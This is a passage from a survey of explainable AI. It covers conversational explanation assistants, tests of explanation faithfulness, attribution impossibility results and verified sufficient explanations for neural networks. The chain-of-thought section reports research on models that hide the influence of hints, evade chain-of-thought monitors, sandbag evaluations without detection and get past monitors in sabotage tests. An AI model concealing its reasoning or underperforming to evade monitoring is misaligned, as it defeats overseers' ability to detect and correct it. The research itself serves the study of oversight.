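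*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a single language model checks facts or answers commonsense questions, parses the user's questions about its answers and writes explanations of those answers. Separate software still computes word attributions, and templates frame the replies.

LLMCheckup's main technical change is to parse user input with two prompts instead of a grammar that constrains the output. The first prompt lists all operations and tells the language model to choose one, and the second tells it to fill in the details. With the 70-billion-parameter model Stable Beluga 2, exact matches rose from 67.2% with the grammar to 88.2% with the two prompts. Without the grammar, the language model can output an operation that doesn't exist or an example number that the user never typed, so the software replaces an unknown operation with the most similar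 known one and deletes such numbers.

| System | Test questions | Best parser | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | 146 to 200 per dataset, reworded by crowd workers | T5 Large, fine-tuned | 64–77% |
| InterroLang | Questions that participants typed in its user study | BERT with adapters | 79–84% |
| LLMCheckup | 119 hand-made questions | Stable Beluga 2, two prompts | 88% |

The table doesn't show steady progress, because the systems have different operations and the test questions differ in difficulty. InterroLang's test is the closest to real use. Feldhus and colleagues still say the task is far from solved, and their parser turns roughly one question in five or six into the wrong program.

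### Letting a language model choose the tools

In all three systems, the developers attached a computation to each operation. Newer assistants leave more of the planning to a language model. In *ECHO*, Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an assistant of the same name on a film recommender, a heart-disease classifier and a model of student performance. ECHO gives a language model descriptions of the available tools. It generates some of these tools, such as one that runs a prediction, from the code of the model being explained. Other tools read the source code or query the training data.

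When a user asks a question, ECHO proposes a sequence of tools and gives reasons for it. The user can edit this plan before it runs. If an employee asks whether the loan model follows the bank's policy, the plan might include reading the model's source code, which would be enough to check a rule this short. It might also include a step called "Knowledge Retrieval", which, despite its name, has a language model answer from its training without searching any documents. That step could explain what a credit policy is, but the employee would have good reason to remove it because it couldn't establish whether the loan model follows one.

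The choice of tool can also narrow an answer without the user noticing. If she asks how to get a different result, ECHO looks for the most similar case in the dataset that has that result. A smaller change might be enough, but ECHO won't find it unless a customer in the dataset has the resulting values.

*Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a language-model assistant for a model that predicts cardiovascular risk. A clinician can ask which variables the model uses and which patients its developers trained it on. After the assistant calculates a patient's risk, the clinician can ask why the model gave that prediction, and the assistant uses an explanation method to answer.

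### What connects an answer to the model

The most restrictive design is a fixed menu of questions. *XAgent*, which Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert built for German credit data, comes close to this. The user types freely, but a classifier matches her sentence to a question on a fixed list. If the match is too uncertain, XAgent shows her the five most similar questions and she picks one. For most questions on the list, the software applies an explanation method to the credit model, so the answer depends on that model. If she picked the question herself, she also knows exactly which question the answer addresses. The drawback is that people ask many questions that no list contains, as the IBM interviews showed.

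XAgent then passes the finished answer to the language model Llama-2, with instructions to improve the wording without adding or omitting anything, but nothing enforces those instructions. In one screenshot published by Nguyen and colleagues, the reworded text lists the values the user can choose from and then awkwardly refers to them as "the following values". It would be much worse if Llama-2 dropped a "not", and a user who saw only the reworded text couldn't detect the error.

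Any assistant in which a language model reports tool results can give a wrong answer about the loan model if the tool output is wrong, or if the language model calls the wrong tool, gives it the wrong inputs or misreports the output. ECHO lets the user inspect the steps it ran as well as the final answer, so she can check much of this herself, which she couldn't do with a plain chat window.

When a language model answers without calling a tool, there is no tool output to check the answer against. For example, the employee might give a general chatbot the bank's policy and ask whether the applicant would still get her loan with a low income. The chatbot would probably answer no, because the policy requires a high income. That answer is plausible but false, because the loan model, which the chatbot has never run, would approve her.

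Systems often mix these designs. XAgent lets Llama-2 answer questions about terminology from its own knowledge, and Nguyen and colleagues say they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. That may be acceptable for a definition, which the user can look up elsewhere. It is riskier in LLMCheckup, where the language model explains its own predictions. Using the same model for both is some advantage, but *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation behind the output. LLMCheckup shows these rationales in the same window as computed attributions and suggests a rationale as a next step after an attribution, so a user could easily take both for the same kind of evidence.

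### Questioning a language model about itself

In LLMCheckup, the user directs most of the conversation. She enters a text, asks which words mattered, requests a counterfactual or changes the prompt, and the system suggests related operations. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the language model should take a more active role. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help her understand the model better. The model would answer her questions and also offer information she hasn't asked for.

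An employee who assumes that the loan model follows the bank's policy has no reason to ask how it treats low-income applicants. An assistant that noticed her assumption could tell her anyway.

Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the proposal with hypothetical examples. In one, a chess model works out what a player can already do and designs puzzles to teach her strategies unknown to human players. In another, researchers disable connections inside a language model, or strengthen some of its internal activity, then ask it to explain what changed and compare its explanation with what they did. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence the researchers already have, which should be harder than misleading someone who can see only its answers.

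Outside that setting, the proposal depends on a cooperative model. In June 2025, Kim and colleagues judged that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use the time before that might change. They think methods that inspect a model's internals directly may be a better fit for safety-critical uses, such as checking for hidden goals, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. This can happen without deception. If the loan assistant fails to mention the low-income approvals, an employee who is used to such warnings may be less likely to check for herself.

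Different users will also steer the conversation differently and get different explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* objects that this makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues raise the problem themselves, and suggest that the language model write a summary at the end for people to check and share. A summary would help people compare explanations, but if it rests only on the language model's own account, it is no better evidence about the computation than the conversation was. A record of the researchers' interventions and the resulting outputs would be more useful, because other people could repeat the interventions.

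Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, complain that much research on conversational explanation still treats conversation as a way to deliver a finished explanation. They want researchers to study timing, tone and earlier conversation as part of the explanation. In one of their scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it raised a concern. She gets an accurate list of clinical scores, finds it confusing and never raises the matter with her doctor.

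These scenarios are composites, so they illustrate a problem without showing how common it is. Another scenario suggests that more natural conversation can make the problem worse. A travel assistant tells a man named David that it chose a destination because he mentioned a child and said he liked the outdoors. He is pleased, but he can't tell whether those details affected the choice or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. He could find out more by repeating the request without mentioning the child and seeing whether the destination changes. He would need to do this several times because the answers may vary.

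## Whether an explanation is true of the model

David can test whether the assistant's explanation is faithful to what the model did by repeating his request without mentioning the child. If he is pleased with the explanation, that shows only that it is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. Biecek and Samek describe an image classifier for which the two differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that it recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photos. If it labelled a photo "horse" because of the tag, "it has a mane and long legs" would be plausible but not faithful. Most people would take the faithful explanation, "it has a copyright tag", for a mistake.

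### Testing an explanation against the model

A common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. TalkToModel's score for choosing between LIME and SHAP works roughly like this. A false explanation can pass this test. Suppose an employee tells the loan applicant who has all three features that only her credit history mattered. Deleting features one at a time supports this claim, because income and loan size can stand in for each other. Only deleting both reveals the error, and a model with many features has far too many combinations to test them all.

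The result also depends on what replaces the deleted feature. If a tester blacks out part of a photo, the prediction may change simply because the photo now looks unlike anything in the training data, even if that part didn't matter.

Another test replaces the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. A heat map that only traces the outlines of objects in a photo would fail this test. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model, though, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe the model wrongly.

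In a more direct test, someone reads the explanation, predicts the model's output on altered inputs and compares the predictions with what the model does. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Knowing the loan model's rule is enough to predict all eight outputs, but someone who knows only that history matters most can't predict the output for a customer with a good history, a low income and a large loan.

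*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, software that automates the search for such test cases. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. One prompt asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30. It also occurred with other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", so the meaning of the names was apparently the cause.

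This kind of test can't distinguish two models that produce the same outputs in different ways, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. A good guesser may also predict correctly without an explanation, so a fair test needs a comparison group that hasn't seen one.

### What attributions can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't, in general, safely infer from Shapley values what a change in a feature would do, even though Shapley values come with proofs of their properties. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or locally accurate in Lundberg and Lee's terms, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over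 the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary over an interval around the input's value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

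With one feature the reason is easy to see. Suppose a model scores applicants by income alone, the applicant earns 30,000 euros, and the baseline is a single customer who earns 60,000. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income:

$$\phi = f(30{,}000) - f(60{,}000)$$

Two models can both give a score of 0.5 at 30,000 and 0.2 at 60,000, so that income's attribution is +0.3 in each. In one, the score rises to 0.6 at 35,000 before it falls, while in the other it drops to 0.4 at 35,000 and keeps falling. The applicant can't learn from the attribution whether earning 5,000 more would help or hurt her. If either model gave the other customer 0.8, the attribution would become −0.3, even if the model's scores near the applicant's income stayed the same.

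Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the score rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any rule she might use,

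$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already gives one half for each, so no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether increasing a single feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and methods based on the gradient at the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Nobody could have known in advance which method would work on which dataset.

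The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model because its features take only two values. But the loan model had the same problem, since a different scoring model gave exactly the same Shapley values for the applicant.

Querying the model repeatedly is more reliable. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score changes when one feature moves within a range of width $\delta$, and that the score can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. A change of size $\varepsilon$ must then spread over a stretch of nearby values, which makes it hard for random queries to miss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ queries detect it with probability

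$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and that the test never raises a false alarm when the model ignores the feature. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries find the change 92% of the time. With ten features moving together, the test needs about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%, because the cost grows exponentially. The user also has to know $L$. A yes/no decision has no such limit because it can jump at any point, so she would need to query the score behind the decision.

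*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the bank records both income and monthly salary deposits. Of two equally accurate models, one might rely mostly on income and the other on deposits, so a faithful ranking could put a different feature first for each. Retraining could then reverse the ranking while hardly changing the predictions.

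Developers can also build models whose explanations conceal what the models use, according to a survey that Biecek and Samek cite.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin's case for readable models in high-stakes decisions starts from problems like these. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model on every input. If it did, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original.
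2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and users usually can't tell which.
3. When a decision affects someone's credit, health or liberty, a wrong explanation can do serious harm, for instance by hiding a mistake that the person could have challenged.
4. For data with meaningful features, such as a table of loan applications, developers can usually find a readable model that is about as accurate.
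5. So for high-stakes decisions, anyone who wants to use an opaque model should first have to show that no readable model does as well.

The first premise is convincing for explanations that try to summarise the whole model, but much less convincing for narrow claims. "With a low income she would still get the loan" is true of the loan model, and would be just as true of a neural network with the same outputs. Programs can also prove some narrow explanations correct, such as sufficient explanations. Others reply that faithfulness matters little for a single decision if the explanation lets a person check the answer directly.

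Most of the disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. (*The Attribution Impossibility* starts from the same observation, that equally good models can use different features.) This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, so a bank has to try it on its own data. The argument seems strong for a table with 30 columns and weak for photos or free text, where no readable model is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks. Small gaps can matter too, since losing one percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 applications means wrong predictions for 1,000 more people.

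Another objection is that people may misread a model even when its whole formula is visible, for example by reading one weight at a time. A formula might add 3 points for each extra 1,000 euros of salary and subtract 1 point for each extra 1,000 euros of total income, which includes salary. Someone who reads only the weight on total income will probably conclude that earning more hurts an applicant. But a 1,000-euro raise increases both figures, so the applicant gains 2 points.

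The built-in explanations of more complex "readable" models can go wrong. Prototype classifiers explain an image by showing typical image parts that resemble parts of it. Biecek and Samek report a 2025 study in which subtle changes to the input led such a classifier to explain a picture of a bird with prototypes of cars. Rudin could fairly answer that this is an argument for simpler models, but it also means that built-in explanations should be tested even when a model is called interpretable.

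### When a language model explains itself

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews evidence that this text often isn't a record of the model's computation. When researchers reordered the answer options in a way that favoured one of them, the older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option and never mentioned the order in their reasoning. In another case, a model got a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, but analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Models can also write down a wrong step, correct it internally without saying so, and still reach the right answer.

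In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

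Newer results vary a lot with the model and its settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured how often a model follows a cue and how often its reasoning records this. When the user stated the cue explicitly and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed it, the reasoning recorded the cue in 15% of answers at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high. The model followed the cue about equally often at each level, so the share of all answers with an unrecorded influence fell by about four fifths from low to high effort. Some of this improvement may come from the measurement, because longer reasoning gives the grader more chances to find a relevant phrase. Three other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, changed little.

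The evidence is more encouraging for influences that take work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on hints they had to decode first, for example from arithmetic expressions. A model that needs to write down its working to use a hint can't easily leave the hint out. But the models also tended to write out their reasoning when they could have decoded the hint silently. The paper suggests that later stages of training may entrench this habit, but offers no definitive explanation. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, so the result doesn't apply to a model that is trying to hide something.

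OpenAI and other developers use chains of thought to look for signs of misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable to the extent that someone can identify important facts about its actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one type of test in which researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. This requires less than full faithfulness, because the chain of thought can omit a great deal and still contain the fact the monitor needs.

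Even this weaker property seems to be declining. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also stressed that the findings come largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade the monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence of what Astra can conceal than of how often it does so in normal use.

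OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. They acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the increases suggest that monitorability may decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

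Training can improve what models report about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, teaching each to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change its own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcripts. The improvement didn't seem to come from introspection, because in a separate comparison Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

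### Reading explanations from activations

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read the explanation from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Sparse autoencoders split activations into components that people can label. Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in sentences, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

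Researchers have mostly validated such tools in auditing games. They train a model to have a secret, such as a hidden objective, then check whether an investigator with the tool uncovers it more often than one without. All three kinds of tool have helped investigators in these games.

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for examining a model's activations on behaviour that nobody had planted. An investigator model, usually Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. With a tool, it could also examine the activations up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the investigator didn't help. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but they misled the investigator or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel out the benefit.

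Their explanation for the difference is plausible. A planted secret tends to appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In the `randomNum` case, the cause is already in the prompt. A tool might well report "parameter names" and "range of values", but the investigator needs to know that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link of this kind for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

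These results don't rule out better tools. Karvonen and colleagues let the investigator read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment itself. They also point out that anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need the tools for these questions. The tools are meant for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested. A wrong reading would be much harder to notice in those cases.

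### Judging explanations by the thousand

Companies that generate explanations in large numbers can't test each one like this. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. Those from industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges to evaluate open-ended text. The interviewees also found the judges' scores hard to interpret. ExCritique is a dashboard for examining both the explanations and the scores, and the paper applies it to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images.

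It shows three scores between 0 and 1. Visual Fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options. Concept Attribution is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions. Users can filter examples by the range of each score and open one to see how the software calculated its scores.

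In one example, a model labeled the relationship between a cow and a sheep "symbiotic" when the correct answer was "competitive". The explanation scored a perfect 1 on Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals. It scored only 0.479 on Contrastiveness because it supported "competitive" (0.995) slightly more than "symbiotic" (0.915), and $0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) \approx 0.479$.

None of the three scores measures faithfulness, because they compare the explanation with the image and the answer options, not with the computation that produced the answer. The model in the study chose its answer before writing the explanation, so an explanation could score well on all three and still give reasons that played no part in the choice.

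Sixteen people with machine-learning experience, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface that had the same information but no interactive filters. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with possible problems using ExCritique and 1.69 using the spreadsheet. The difference of 0.75 is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 1.47. Hossain and colleagues didn't check whether participants were right, so some of the extra flags may be false alarms. Participants felt they understood the explanations' quality better with ExCritique (a median rating of 6.5 out of 7, against 5.5). Their trust in the automated scores didn't differ significantly between the interfaces, and several found faults in the scores, such as the image-checking model being asked questions that had little to do with the explanation.

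## Explanations that come with a proof

Scores like these can't establish that an explanation is true of the model, but a program can sometimes prove it for a sufficient explanation, a set of features that fixes the prediction on its own. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the condition for a set $S$, a model $f$ and an input $x$ as

$$\forall z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

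Here $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$, and $z$ can be any possible input. For the loan applicant with a good history (H), a high income (I) and a small loan (L), the sets {H, I} and {H, L} both meet the condition.

For images, a claim about every possible picture is usually too much to ask. A common version lets the other features move only a limited distance $\varepsilon$ from their actual values:

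$$\forall \tilde x \text{ with } \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon: \quad f(x_S; \tilde x_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and each can change by up to 0.1, a black pixel can turn dark grey but not white.

The full set of features always meets both conditions, so a useful explanation also has to be small. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is a smallest explanation if no sufficient set has fewer features. For the loan applicant, {H, I} and {H, L} are each both subset-minimal and smallest. Now suppose the bank also approves anyone with a guarantor (G), and an applicant has all four features. The smallest explanation is {G}. {H, L} is also subset-minimal, since dropping either feature could lead to a refusal, but it is twice as large.

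### Deleting features one at a time

The standard algorithm, delete-and-verify, starts by holding every feature fixed, then tries to release them one by one. For the original loan applicant, it works as follows.

1. Release H. The model would refuse her with a poor history, so the algorithm keeps H.
2. Release I. The model approves her with either income, so the algorithm drops I.
3. Release L too, which leaves only H. The model refuses a good history with a low income and a large loan, so the algorithm keeps L.

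The result is {H, L}. In the order H, L, I, the result is {H, I}. One pass is enough, because a feature that is needed when the algorithm holds more features is still needed when it holds fewer. The order also affects the size of the result. With the guarantor in the model, trying G first leads to {H, L} or {H, I}, while trying G last leads to {G}.

Counterfactuals give the same two answers for the original applicant. Changing her history can reverse her approval, and so can changing her income and loan size together. A sufficient explanation has to rule out both changes, so it must contain H and at least one of I and L.

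### Sufficient with a stated probability

Credit history alone isn't sufficient, but holding it preserves the approval with probability 3/4 if all profiles are equally likely. Under the strict condition, a single exceptional input can force another feature into the explanation. Many researchers therefore accept a set if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal D}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta$$

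where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of the data and $\delta$ is a chosen probability. With $\delta = 0.7$, history alone would be enough.

Under the relaxed condition, fixing more features can lower the probability that the prediction is preserved. For an approved applicant with a good history, a low income and a small loan, fixing only the history preserves the approval with probability 3/4. Fixing the low income as well lowers the probability to 1/2, because approval then depends on the loan size.

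This can make delete-and-verify return a larger set than necessary. With $\delta = 0.7$ and the order H, L, I, the algorithm keeps H and L and drops I, ending with {H, L} although {H} would have passed. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding even a subset-minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Fast algorithms do exist for the strict condition.

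Bassan and colleagues found that averaging over all inputs removes the problem. Their global measure is the probability that two applicants who share the features in $S$ get the same decision. In the loan model, this probability is 17/32 when $S$ is empty, 13/16 when it contains history, and 7/8 when it contains history and income. The probability never falls as features are added, so a program can find a subset-minimal set quickly, even for a neural network, if it measures the probabilities on a fixed dataset. However, the resulting explanation describes the model in general, and an applicant who asks about her own case needs the local version. Merlin-Arthur classifiers, in which one network selects features and another classifies from them, offer another kind of probabilistic guarantee.

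### How a program proves it for a neural network

For the loan model a program can try every combination, but a numerical feature has far too many possible values. Neural-network verifiers get around this by computing with whole ranges of values. Consider a tiny network with the score

$$s(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$$

which approves an applicant if the score is at least 0.4. For an applicant with $a = 1$, the claim to prove is that $a$ alone is a sufficient explanation while $b$ varies between 0 and 1.

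The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. The sum $a + b$ lies between 1 and 2, so the first term does too, and the second term lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the difference is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$. This is below 0.4, so the calculation proves nothing. The score is actually 1 for every $b$ in the range. The bound is loose because it combines the first term's minimum, at $b = 0$, with the second term's maximum, at $b = 1$.

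The verifier can then split the range of $b$ at 0.5 and repeat the calculation on each half.

| Range of $b$ | First term | Second term | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |

Both halves stay above 0.4 and together cover the whole range, which completes the proof. On larger networks, verifiers keep splitting until every piece passes or they find an input that changes the prediction.

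Splitting is also the main reason the proof takes so much computation. In this example, a piece of width $w$ gives a lowest score of $1 - w$, so a threshold of 0.9 would require ten pieces. If six free features each had to be cut into ten, there would be a million pieces.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Boetius and colleagues describe linear bound propagation, which uses linear functions of the input as bounds instead of fixed minimum and maximum values. In the example, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so the score is $(a+b) - b$. The two $b$ terms cancel, leaving $a$, and the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting.

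If the verifier runs out of time, delete-and-verify can keep the feature it was testing. The explanation is then still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. The same software can prove that a model's behaviour meets a specification. The free inputs are then all those that the specification covers.

### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

Delete-and-verify makes one query per feature. Finding the smallest explanation is harder because the program has to compare whole sets of features. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for neural networks, this problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

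The question is whether there is a set of at most $k$ features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same for every setting of the other features. Checking a single candidate set already requires a verifier, whose own problem is NP-hard. Finding the right set adds a search, and under standard assumptions a program may need exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree. A bank that follows Rudin's advice and uses such a tree because it is readable may therefore still have trouble finding one for a decision, at least if the tree is large.

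### VeriX and faster searches

*VeriX* (Wu, 2024) computes subset-minimal explanations for neural networks. It ranks the features by how sensitive the output is to them to decide which to test first. For an image of a handwritten 2, the explanation included many of the digit's white pixels, but also black pixels from the background. The network used the black pixels on the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3.

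Wu's team also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway from pictures taken by a camera on the wing. The explanations included the lane markings, as expected, but also the bottom middle of the picture. Wu suggests that the network has to take account of whether the centreline is there.

Wu compares VeriX with Anchors, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues that uses sampling to look for features that are nearly sufficient. Anchors explained a network's classification of a "keep right" sign by selecting segments of the image. When those segments appeared on a different background, the network classified the image as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. This is a serious failure, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because VeriX guarantees the prediction only against small changes to the other pixels. Its own explanations might also fail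 on a new background.

VeriX has to query the full network for every feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by running many of the queries on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class lies entirely above all the others, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

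Their example is a network with three input features and two classes. With features 2 and 3 held fixed, the original network's score ranges from 46 to 55 for the predicted class and from 15 to 22 for the other class. Merging three hidden neurons into one widens these ranges to 31 to 59 and 12 to 28. The ranges still don't overlap, so the smaller network is sufficient for the proof.

With only feature 3 held, the merged network gives ranges of 17–59 and 4–28. These overlap, but the merging may have caused that. The program therefore runs the original network on an input where the merged network fails. If the original's prediction changes, the program must keep the feature it was trying to release. If not, the program undoes part of the merging and tries again. Here, merging only two of the three neurons gives 37–55 and 8–22, which don't overlap, and this proves that feature 3 is enough.

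Bassan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They also measured how many pixels remained in the explanation when they stopped the program early, after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| Dataset | Average time, full network | Average time, with merging | Pixels at the time limit, full network | Pixels at the time limit, with merging |
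|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The traffic-sign explanations still took almost three hours each. Anchors needed about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations for MNIST were sufficient, 17% for GTSRB and 3% for CIFAR-10. Anchors does not guarantee strict sufficiency, so these figures mainly show how far an explanation that is nearly sufficient on a sample can be from a proved one. The proved explanations are still impractical for a person waiting at a screen, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest current models.

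### Networks that make the search easier

Some networks have a structure that makes the smallest explanation much easier to find. A neural additive model sends each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes/no decision, the model compares this sum with a threshold.

The loan model with the guarantor has an equivalent form of this kind. Its score is $3G + 2H + I + L$, and it approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant with all four features has 7 points, so she can lose 4 and still get the loan. She would lose 3 points without the guarantor, 2 with a poor history, and 1 each with a low income or a large loan. To hold as few features as possible, the program should release those worth the fewest points first. Income, loan size and history are worth $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ points together, so it can release all three and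 hold only G.

Delete-and-verify in the order G, H, I, L does worse. Releasing G uses 3 points, which leaves too few to release H. The algorithm then releases I and has to keep L, so it ends with {H, L}.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to bound how far each small network can lower the score. The verifier narrows these bounds until it can sort the features by that amount. A binary search then finds how many features the program can release. For 1,000 features, the search takes about ten queries to the full model, in addition to the work on the small networks. The next table compares the results with those of delete-and-verify, which tried features in an order based on sensitivity.

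| Dataset | Features in smallest explanation | Time | Features from delete-and-verify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The gain is large on the breast-cancer data. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order already produced explanations of almost the same size, and on HELOC the new method was slower.

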